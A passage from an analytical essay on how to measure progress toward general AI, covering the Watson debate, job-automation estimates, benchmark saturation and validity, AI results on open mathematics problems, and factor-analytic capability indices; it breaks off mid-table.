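Watson is a good test case because *Jeopardy!* looks broad. The clues cover many subjects and are full of puns. Ridley gives the example of a clue describing a tedious speech by something found on top of a pie, which Watson answered with "meringue harangue". Winning was therefore better evidence of breadth than winning at chess. But every task had the same form, a short answer to a short clue, and IBM had built Watson for the game. With that much preparation, a narrow system had a decent chance of winning, so the likelihood ratio was modest.

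Kurzweil replied in 2011 and returned to the argument in his book *How to Create a Mind* (2012). According to Ridley, who found the reply persuasive, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design may be simpler than it looks, because the genome specifies the brain with only about 25 million bytes of information and the brain repeats the same basic pattern-recognizing circuits perhaps 300 million times. Kurzweil also argued that AI designs were converging on the way brains work.

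These points respond to the complexity brake but do little to address the charge of brittleness, since the brain could be simple and Watson could still be useless outside question answering. AI Impacts concluded that Allen's article gave too little support to settle even the complexity brake question, and that settling it would take comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI.

Both sides focused heavily on the brain, which turned out to matter less than they expected. Developers built large language models without understanding the brain in detail or copying it. That is closest to the third route, creating something from scratch, on which Allen and Greaves had expected slow progress. Whether the result is equivalent to a brain is still disputed, but "domain-specific" no longer describes the leading systems well.

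### When one model does many tasks

The best answer to the objections above is that one model now writes software, solves mathematics problems and answers legal questions with the same learned weights. The successes of 2002 came from separate programs, and we knew that people had engineered each one. We can't explain one model's successes that way, which rules out some of the old alternatives to general ability. A list of those successes is therefore a different kind of evidence from Kurzweil's list.

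*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general capability, or its success may depend on conditions that the tests share, such as familiar interfaces, overlap with the training data, short tasks, or the absence of users and tools to interact with. Adding a test in medicine under the same conditions would not distinguish between these explanations. The right-hand column of the table shows this situation, where the ratio levels off at 2.

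To find out whether a success reflects general ability, testers can change the conditions that might explain it. Suppose a model does well on written legal questions. A tester could give it a client who leaves out an important fact, documents in an unfamiliar format, or a case that develops over several weeks. Success would then be hard to attribute to the conditions of the original test, and one such success could be more informative than ten more written exams. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* also treats correlated performance across domains as stronger evidence than the number of domains, although this correlation still doesn't show that the ability extends to everything.

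Task counts are considerably better evidence of general ability now that a single model performs many tasks, but the model's training is a new shared cause of its successes. When a model is trained on a large part of what people have written, its training data includes many of the tasks that people think of testing. That training may produce general ability, but it may also produce success on a wide range of tasks without it.

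### Chen and colleagues against Marcus

A 2026 dispute in *Nature* was about how to interpret these successes. Chen and his co-authors judge language models as we would judge a person, and conclude that the models meet the conversational and expert tiers of evidence. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment relevant to the conversational tier, in which judges identified the model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.

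In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that Chen and his co-authors have confused performance on tasks with intelligence. The article is a longer version of the three writers' reply in *Nature*, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, published it in his newsletter.

Chen and his co-authors are right that general intelligence does not require perfection. People have false memories and biases, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that AI is a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours, so even a very capable system may fail at things we find obvious. Humans fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature that saw through them. A bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence against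 generality unless a general system would be very unlikely to make it. Repeated failures across many kinds of task would be stronger evidence.

The weaker step is the comparison with how we judge people. When a student wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume that she can also follow a story, learn a new card game and notice when a friend is upset. The medal tests none of these abilities, so we are relying on what we know about people. We can't make the same assumption about a machine with a different design and training. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that a high IQ score, whatever it indicates in a person, does not establish a broad range of abilities in an AI. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. If so, we should be more careful about inferring untested abilities from tested ones.

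This doesn't defeat the whole argument, because Chen and his co-authors cite successes in many domains. But those successes should count as weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than they would in a person.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that benchmark success is not sufficient for general intelligence, for the reason Roitblat gives. They are also right that developers sometimes train models on benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resembles them, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a high score. But neither point shows that the models *lack* general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues need separate evidence for that claim, and they offer several kinds.

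Similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then do it with new pictures, but few would conclude that they reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was, but used different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to give confident answers.

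The difference in process is not a problem in itself, because a general AI doesn't have to do tasks the way humans do. The computer that searches through every arrangement of dominoes still gets the right answer. The overconfidence is more serious, because a person or machine that can't tell when the evidence is poor will do many jobs badly. But a good test could detect this failure of performance, so it doesn't support the broader claim that behaviour provides no insight into general intelligence.

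The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast, so it can't show what current models are unable to do. Firms' returns depend on costs, regulation and how quickly companies reorganize their work, as well as on the models' abilities, so even a very capable model might bring a firm little return.

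They also argue that Chen and his co-authors have changed the meaning of AGI, which originally required flexibility and transfer to new situations. That is a reasonable complaint about the word, but it isn't evidence about what the models can do.

Their most relevant evidence concerns flexibility. They say that current models struggle with long tasks, depend on people to formulate problems and correct mistakes, and are inconsistent outside curated tests. These faults are good evidence against generality if a general system would be unlikely to have them. But this evidence quickly became dated. The reply dismisses AI's mathematical successes as isolated open problems, some of them obscure, that models solved by recombining known techniques. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. By September, GPT-6 Astra was also doing well in the unfamiliar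 environments of ARC-AGI-3.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) suggests measuring generality directly, by how many different tasks a model can do and how reliably it does them, instead of trying to measure "intelligence", which has no stable definition. This would avoid part of the disagreement by replacing it with questions that can be tested. The two sides could agree on a set of new tasks, give the model no special preparation, and write down beforehand how often they expect it to succeed.

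## How tasks, jobs and benchmarks are counted

Anyone who measures generality by counting the different tasks a model can do has to decide what counts as one task (the unit), what total to compare the count with (the denominator) and which tasks to include (the selection). Depending on these choices, the same automation can look like a small fraction of the work or almost all of it.

### One mailbox, several counts

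Suppose a shop has a team that answers customer email. The manager describes the work as four tasks: sorting messages, looking up orders, writing standard replies and handling problems. The shop then installs software that does the first three. The software has automated three of the four tasks on the manager's list, or 75%.

A consultant who spends a week with the team finds that "handling problems" covers twelve tasks, including calming angry customers, deciding when to bend the refund policy, chasing couriers, spotting false claims and answering legal threats. On her list, the software does 3 of 15 tasks, or 20%. If she had instead split the routine work into twelve tasks and left "handling problems" as one, the software would do 12 of 13, or 92%.

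Splitting the tasks that machines can do into smaller ones raises the percentage of tasks counted as automated, and splitting the other tasks lowers it. This can happen without dishonesty, because the engineer who wrote the sorting software knows dozens of steps in sorting, while the staff know the many kinds of problem that come up.

Weighting tasks by time makes the count less sensitive to how the work is divided into tasks. If handling problems takes 60% of the team's hours, the software has taken over the other 40%, whether the manager counts that work as one task or several. The manager needs this figure for staffing, but it doesn't measure generality, because sorting, looking up and replying could fill many hours while requiring much the same ability.

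Automation can also change the units being counted. Frey and Osborne (2013) give a nineteenth-century example in *The Future of Employment*. In a workshop, two men made a plough in 11 operations and 118 hours of labour. A mechanized factory employed 52 workers on 97 separate tasks, 72 of them assisted by steam power, and needed 3.75 hours of labour per plough. Steam assisted with 74% of the factory's tasks, but most of those tasks had not existed separately in the workshop. Dividing the work into small, simple steps was part of how factories mechanized it.

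### When the total changes

Even if everyone agrees on the unit, the total against which progress is measured can grow. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that some problems become apparent only gradually. Engineers can't find out how a driverless car copes with rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and it won't cover enough miles to meet many emergency crews until it can cope with the rubbish. A driverless car from the company Cruise entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete, a hazard few people would have included in a list of driving tasks in advance.

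If engineers list ten driving tasks and solve eight of them, their score is 80%. If they then discover ten more tasks that the car can't do, the score drops to 40%, although the car is no worse. The 80% was an overestimate because half of the tasks were missing from the list.

The post's author expected general AI to take decades, partly for this reason. Some of the post's examples are now out of date. Driverless taxis, for instance, carry paying passengers in several American cities. If the list of known tasks keeps growing, that is a good reason to distrust an early percentage of tasks automated. But the work could still be finished, because engineers may solve new tasks faster than they discover them.

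Kurzweil complained about the opposite bias, in which people stop calling a task AI once a machine can do it. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes how this happened with chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". People stopped seeing chess as a sign of general intelligence once machines had beaten the best players with methods that were useless for most other things.

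In the driving example, the engineers have solved eight of twenty tasks. If people stop counting five of those eight as AI, the count falls to three of fifteen, or 20% instead of 40%. Removing solved tasks this way makes progress look too small, while leaving out undiscovered tasks makes it look too large. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Deep Blue's success made it reasonable to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence. That changes what we should infer from a win at chess, but chess still belongs in the count of tasks machines can do. A good count keeps solved tasks and records when each was added.

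### Counting jobs

One argument for counting jobs rather than tasks is that governments already keep lists of jobs. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his suggestion that the fraction of jobs machines can do would then measure progress toward human-level AI. His sample jobs, listed in lecture slides, included receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner.

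Nilsson then relaxed the test. MIRI explains that he decided machines need only be able to do the jobs, not actually take them over, partly because many current jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. This makes the test fairer but harder to apply, because anyone can look up whether a company has replaced its receptionists, but deciding whether it could replace them requires judgement.

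MIRI suggests settling such questions with a vocational exam for each job. It concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams. A system with general intelligence could presumably train itself for each one in turn.

The employment test has the same weakness as Kurzweil's list, because a separate program could do each job. Even combining the best narrow programs would only produce what MIRI calls a "Kludge AI", which is superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others.

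Nilsson did not want researchers to pass his test with special-purpose systems. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote him as preferring "general-purpose, educable systems", which would start with a limited set of built-in abilities and learn any of thousands of jobs by being taught. Adams and his co-authors also require that the system take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. Watson did not meet this requirement, because moving it from *Jeopardy!* to insurance would have taken significant reprogramming and a lot of human work on the data.

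The amount of teaching a finished system needs before it can do each job may be a better statistic than the fraction of jobs it can do. A system that learned bookkeeping from a manual and a week of corrections, and then learned to plan conferences in the same way, would do well on this measure after only two jobs.

### The 47% figure

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine learning researcher, produced the best-known count of automatable jobs. They estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two.

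Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating the labels to nine job characteristics, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They treated any probability above 0.7 as high risk and added up the workers in those occupations.

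The unit is therefore a whole occupation, and the count includes either everyone in it or nobody. The choice of cutoff also matters a great deal. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, a working paper from the Melbourne Institute, repeated the last step with other cutoffs:

| Cutoff for "high risk" | Share of US workers |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
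| 0.95 | 17% |

(Their figure at 0.7 differs slightly from the original 47%.) Nothing about the technology favours one of these cutoffs over the others.

Coelli and Borland mainly criticise the 70 hand labels, which the rest of the method depends on. The group labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors. According to O\*NET, people in that occupation interview workers, supervise audits and recommend changes in how a company operates. The group also had to assume that plenty of data was available, which leaves out the work of collecting it. Frey and Osborne had argued that dexterity was an obstacle to automation, but their model gave higher probabilities to occupations that needed more of it.

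Frey and Osborne tested their model by hiding half of the labels and checking whether it could predict them, which it did well. This is evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the test compared the model's predictions with the opinions of the same people who had labeled the training data.

Coelli and Borland then found that employment grew from 2013 to 2018 by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the rest. Occupations with a higher predicted probability of automation tended to grow more slowly. But once they accounted for whether each occupation was routine and whether it was manual, a distinction economists already used, the predictions added no significant information. The number of personal care aides, an occupation predicted to be at high risk, nearly doubled to more than two million.

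This is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne than it might seem. They estimated which jobs computers could do, and said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Five years is also a short time to test a forecast about a decade or two. But people used the 47% figure to forecast job losses, and an older, simpler method worked at least as well for that.

The order of automation that Frey and Osborne predicted also looks wrong in hindsight. They expected scientific work to be among the safest because it needs creativity, and they gave mathematicians as an example. They labelled dishwashers as automatable. In 2026 AI is solving famous open problems in mathematics, and restaurants still employ people to wash dishes. Mathematicians do more than solve problems, so AI hasn't fully automated their occupation either, but it can already do the part that Frey and Osborne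 expected to take longest to automate.

### Could do, is used for, does alone

The word "automatable" covers several things that a current count should separate. Suppose that, of the consultant's fifteen email tasks, a general model could do eleven if given the right information and permissions, the staff use it for six, and it does three with nobody checking the result. The shop could truthfully report 73%, 40% or 20% of the tasks as automatable, depending on which of these it counts.

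The 73% is the most relevant to whether the model is general, because it describes ability. It is also the hardest to establish, since nobody has watched the model do five of those eleven tasks in this shop. The 40% is based on what people do, which depends on price, habit and company rules as well as on the model. The 20% comes closest to measuring agency, but it can be too low for reasons unrelated to ability, for example if the shop's lawyers insist that a person approve every refund.

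One figure can change without the others changing. If the shop drops its rule about refunds, the model will do more tasks alone without having improved. A much better model could also come out and leave the usage figures unchanged for a year.

### Counting benchmarks

A benchmark has a fixed set of items and a scoring rule, so it avoids many of the arguments about what an occupation involves. People often count the benchmarks AI has "solved", which usually means saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated.

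Their measure compares the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The standard error is the amount by which the difference would typically vary by chance. If the gap between the models is small compared with the standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. For a model that scores s on a test with n items, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the squared standard error as s(1 − s)/√n, then add the values for the two models. The usual formula divides by n, but they use √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high.

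Here is what the index gives for some invented scores:

| Items in the test | Best score | Fifth-best score | Saturation index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 95% | 80% | 0.11 |
| 400 | 95% | 93% | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 93% | 0.70 |
| 400 | 31% | 29% | 0.98 |

The last row has the highest index even though all five models fail most of the items. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that top models can be indistinguishable while still far from the ceiling. They call this stagnation and say that it is often hard to tell apart in practice from models reaching the ceiling. Their result therefore means that 29 of the 60 benchmarks no longer do much to separate the top models, not that AI has mastered 29 of 60 tasks.

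The count of 29 also depends on the formula's use of √n. With the usual n instead, the index in the second row would fall from 0.93 to 0.24. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole set, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), but their order stayed roughly the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

Benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated. Benchmarks written by experts also seemed to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age.

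Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. That is plausible, because developers can learn what a test is like without seeing its items. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak evidence for it.

If a test covers a task well and is saturated, meaning that every leading model gets nearly everything right, the models can probably do the task. This inference depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

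### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Many benchmark designers offer little evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), summarizing that review, reports that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were measuring or none at all, and slightly under half included no justification or evidence that they measured it.

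Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which goes further than the review supports. A test of arithmetic might measure arithmetic very well even if its designers never justified it in writing. The missing evidence matters much more for a test of "reasoning" or "understanding", where reasonable people could disagree about whether the items fit the name. If half the tests in a tally are of this kind, the tally may be counting the names of tests rather than the abilities those names describe.

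Contamination can also inflate the count of passed benchmarks. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions from its training data. It will score 68%. If the pass mark is 65%, the benchmark is counted as passed only because of the memorized answers.

Developers can also inflate a score without a leak, by optimizing for the test. Suppose a lab has ten versions of a model, each with a true ability of 70%, and runs them all on a test of 500 questions. Chance moves each score by about two points. If those errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average, and the lab can report that version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.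 A reader who assumed one model had earned all the scores would have overestimated its breadth.

Branford and Kraft also describe developers who choose training examples that closely resemble the items in SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The model learns from these examples, but what it learns may not carry over to other software.

Another of their cases is FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with an impressive score. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no good way to check whether it kept the agreement, though none of this is evidence that it broke it.

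Errors in a benchmark can also make models look less capable than they are. Akhtar and colleagues mention OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of SWE-bench, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

The selection of tasks for benchmarks is a separate problem that better security would not fix. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, so its designers favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. Akhtar and colleagues excluded benchmarks with ambiguous scoring from their study, which was sensible for their purposes but left a set that favours such tasks even more. In the shop, a test of sorting messages would be easy to build because each message has a correct folder, but a test of calming angry customers would need judges, who might disagree.

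When a computer can mark attempts at a task, the task is easier to count and also easier for models to practise. AI may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to count, in which case benchmark tallies will tend to rise faster than ability on other tasks.

An AI system could pass many human exams and still have a basic weakness that none of them test. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, pointed out in a 2021 chapter for the OECD that people designed these exams to tell human beings apart, or to judge whether a person is fit for something. Their designers had no reason to test things that nearly everyone can do, such as remembering a conversation from last week.

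### Broader conclusions need more evidence

Over decades, psychologists have developed validity theory to work out what they can infer from a test score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this theory to machine learning. A score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and broader conclusions require defending more of them.

Suppose the shop's software sorts 94% of 2,000 test messages correctly. The table shows what else we would need to know before drawing each conclusion. Each conclusion also depends on the information in the rows above it.

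| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| It will sort about 94% of this shop's future messages correctly | The test messages were a random sample, and the developers kept them out of training |
| It will do about as well at other shops | Results from shops with different products and customers |
| It can sort customer email | A case that the folders and the scoring rule capture what sorting is for |
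| The shop should let it sort without supervision | The cost of its mistakes, and who bears it |

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs name the object in a photograph. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress on image classification in general.

When another group rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, the models did about 11% to 14% worse. The group attributed the drop to subtle differences in the photographs. Years of optimization toward the old test are a less likely cause, because the gap was smaller for newer models, which had had more time to benefit from it.

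The scoring rule was also odd, because a program could make five guesses and only one had to be right. It would get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if it answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan". About one picture in five had several plausible labels, but only one of them counted as correct.

However, models that did better on ImageNet usually also did better on the rebuilt test and on other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept that ImageNet tracked progress in the field, but not that its error rates measure how well programs classify images in general.

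Task counts usually rely on claims about absolute levels of ability, which held up less well. Counting a benchmark as "solved" by AI is such a claim. A claim about general AI also requires generalizing from the counted tasks to all the human cognitive tasks that nobody has tested.

### Counting open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid some of these difficulties, though the choice of problems still matters. No model can memorize the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, and a computer can check a formal proof.

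Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes up to that August had come from the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed thousands. One result, a counterexample to his 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, was historically significant. In a tally of solved Erdős problems, it would count the same as the answer to a question that nobody had thought about since he asked it.

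A tally of solved problems should also include the failed attempts. Around the end of July 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. Counting failures, each solution would have cost up to $4,000 if the company tried 20 problems, and up to $200,000 if it tried 1,000, with a success rate of 1%.

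OpenAI did give a denominator for its next release, on October 6, when it published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore got some result on 9.3% of the problems and fully solved about 5.9%. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. We can't conclude from the lower rate that the model was worse without knowing whether the problems were equally hard.

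The same release included results on 90 of the "top 500" open problems, or 18%. The list is from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses language models to compare problems in pairs and rank them by importance. A substantial special case can be listed separately from the general problem, so one proof could settle several entries. Of the 500 problems, 243 were listed as open with some special cases solved, so a count could change greatly depending on whether it gives credit for special cases.

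Pooling results from several systems also raises a count. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI solutions to ten research problems for a project named First Proof. Carolyn Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported that four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten. Seven is a fair count of the problems AI could solve that month, though the best single system may have solved fewer.

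### A fixed list and a base rate

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the most informative count of this kind. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, it finds that 32 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

A count based on this list is much better evidence than a collection of announcements. Papers mention a problem because mathematicians care about it, so an AI company can't improve its score by choosing obscure problems. The count also includes the 68 problems that remain open, so we can see the failures as well as the successes.

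The history provides a base rate, the number of solutions we would expect if nothing had changed. Mathematicians solve famous problems from time to time, so a few solutions in six months would not have meant much. Even at the record pace of four a year, we would expect two in six months. There were sixteen times as many, which is far too large an increase to explain by luck.

djbinder also checked whether AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which might be a narrower skill than proving general statements. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for OpenAI's release is similar, at 78 of 372. So this objection doesn't explain the successes away.

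It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Some of the recent solutions are by AI systems, and others are by people with heavy AI assistance. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which djbinder credits to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with internal Claude models. We could count this as one for AI, one for a person, or one for both. The choice hardly matters for judging whether AI has sped up mathematics, but to find out what a model can do without help, we would need to know who supplied which ideas.

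A count also gives every problem the same weight. On its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, Epoch AI asks whether the problems AI solved early on were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. It built a benchmark of unsolved problems partly to answer these questions, and it sorts the problems into tiers of significance with the help of mathematicians, according to *About FrontierMath*.

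In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that using famous problems as a benchmark harms the subject, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. The proxy used to work well because a person who solved a famous problem nearly always understood something new and could explain it to others. An AI company can now publish hundreds of proofs before anyone has time to absorb them.

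This is a strong objection to measuring progress in *mathematics* by the number of solved problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic about the October results, but he too wants human understanding to remain central. He knew of no direct practical uses for the results, but expected uses to come once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

The objection is weaker when the count is used to measure what AI can do, because a correct proof is evidence of the ability to prove things even if nobody has read it. But proving things is only one of many human abilities. The 32 problems are all in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and they give little evidence about whether the same systems could handle the shop's angry customers.

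### Percentages of the way to general AI

Some people express progress toward general AI as a single percentage. Roitblat's 2025 paper cites an estimate that AI was already 88% of the way there. To interpret this number, we would need to know what it is a percentage of. It could be a share of human tasks, of the abilities that general AI needs, or of the research needed to build it. These shares could differ greatly, because a system might do 88% of the tasks on some list while the last 12% needed most of the research.

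Hendrycks and colleagues estimate a lower figure for GPT-5, 57%, although it is a later and more capable model. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they are percentages of different things. The 57% is at least a share of a defined total, so a critic can dispute whether memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, should count for only a tenth of it.

Even a well-defined percentage does not show how long the remaining progress will take. The 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have been the easy ones, and the scoring does not ensure that the next 30 will be equally hard. Anyone defending a figure like 88% could start by listing what the other 12% contains.

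## Whether one general ability lies behind many scores

A count of passed benchmarks leaves out how the scores vary together. If the models that do best in law also do best in mathematics, they may have something that helps with both.

The table gives invented scores for two groups of five models. The pass mark is 60.

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding | Model | Law | Maths | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
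| A | 20 | 15 | 25 | F | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 30 | G | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 55 | H | 50 | 15 | 60 |
| D | 65 | 70 | 60 | I | 65 | 70 | 25 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 80 | J | 80 | 45 | 55 |

Each column on the left contains the same five scores as the matching column on the right, in a different order, so any count gives the same result for both groups. Here, that is six passes out of fifteen. On the left, D and E each pass all three tasks, while on the right the six passes are spread across four models, none of which passes all three.

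The scores are strongly correlated on the left but not on the right. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. On the left, the correlations are 0.98 (law and maths), 0.98 (law and coding) and 0.92 (maths and coding). On the right, in the same order, they are 0.00, −0.03 and 0.10. Knowing a model's law score would help a lot in guessing its maths score on the left, but not on the right.

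### What a common factor is

Human test scores look more like the left-hand group. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he explained this with a single general factor. A common factor is a number for each test-taker, estimated from the correlations, that accounts for the scores rising and falling together:

standardized score = loading × factor + remainder

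In a one-factor model, each test has its own loading on the factor, and the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't explain are uncorrelated between tests. If law has a loading of 0.9 and maths has 0.8, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When one factor reproduces all the correlations this way, there is no statistical need for a second.

Correlations can't establish that the factor is a part of the model, such as a general reasoning ability. Suppose that fifty companies each write a separate program for every task on a list. The richer companies hire better engineers, so their programs are better at every task, and scores on the different tasks correlate strongly across companies. The common factor is money, even though each program does only one task. Godfrey Thomson, another early psychologist, showed that many small independent abilities can also produce a general factor,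 provided that each test draws on many of them and the tests overlap.

A factor also depends only on differences between test-takers. Suppose we gave models A to E a test of remembering last week's conversation, and all of them scored zero. The correlations among the other three tests would stay the same, so the common factor would look as strong as before. A generation of models can therefore show a strong common factor even if they all share a serious gap.

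### Item response theory

Comparing models by their average scores works only if they took the same tests, and old and new models often haven't. A benchmark that was useful in 2020 may be saturated today, while a 2020 model would score zero on most of today's. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together:

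P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a = 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and someone two units above has an 88% chance. With a = 2, someone one unit above has an 88% chance.

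The formula makes it possible to compare test-takers who have no test in common. Apply it to whole tests, with a = 1 for both, and set the difficulty of test X at 0:

1. Model P scores 50% on X, so its ability is 0.
2. Model Q scores 88% on X, so its ability is 2.
3. Q also scores 50% on the harder test Y, so Y's difficulty is 2.
4. Model R takes only Y and scores 88%, so its ability is 4.

R is four units above P, because Q took both tests and connects them. In practice nobody knows these values beforehand, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

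### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to AI, treating each benchmark as one question and using the model's percentage score in place of P(correct). The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On the resulting scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the order of the models broadly agreed with users' experience.

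The formula assumes each model has a single ability, so a good ranking doesn't show that only one exists. A better check is how well that one number predicts a model's individual scores. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was general capability, and the second was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

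The choice of benchmarks affects the result, as the division of tasks did in the shop's mailbox example. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same. Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are also unreliable, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them.

Epoch AI, a research group, now publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, to show what discrimination does:

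| Index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
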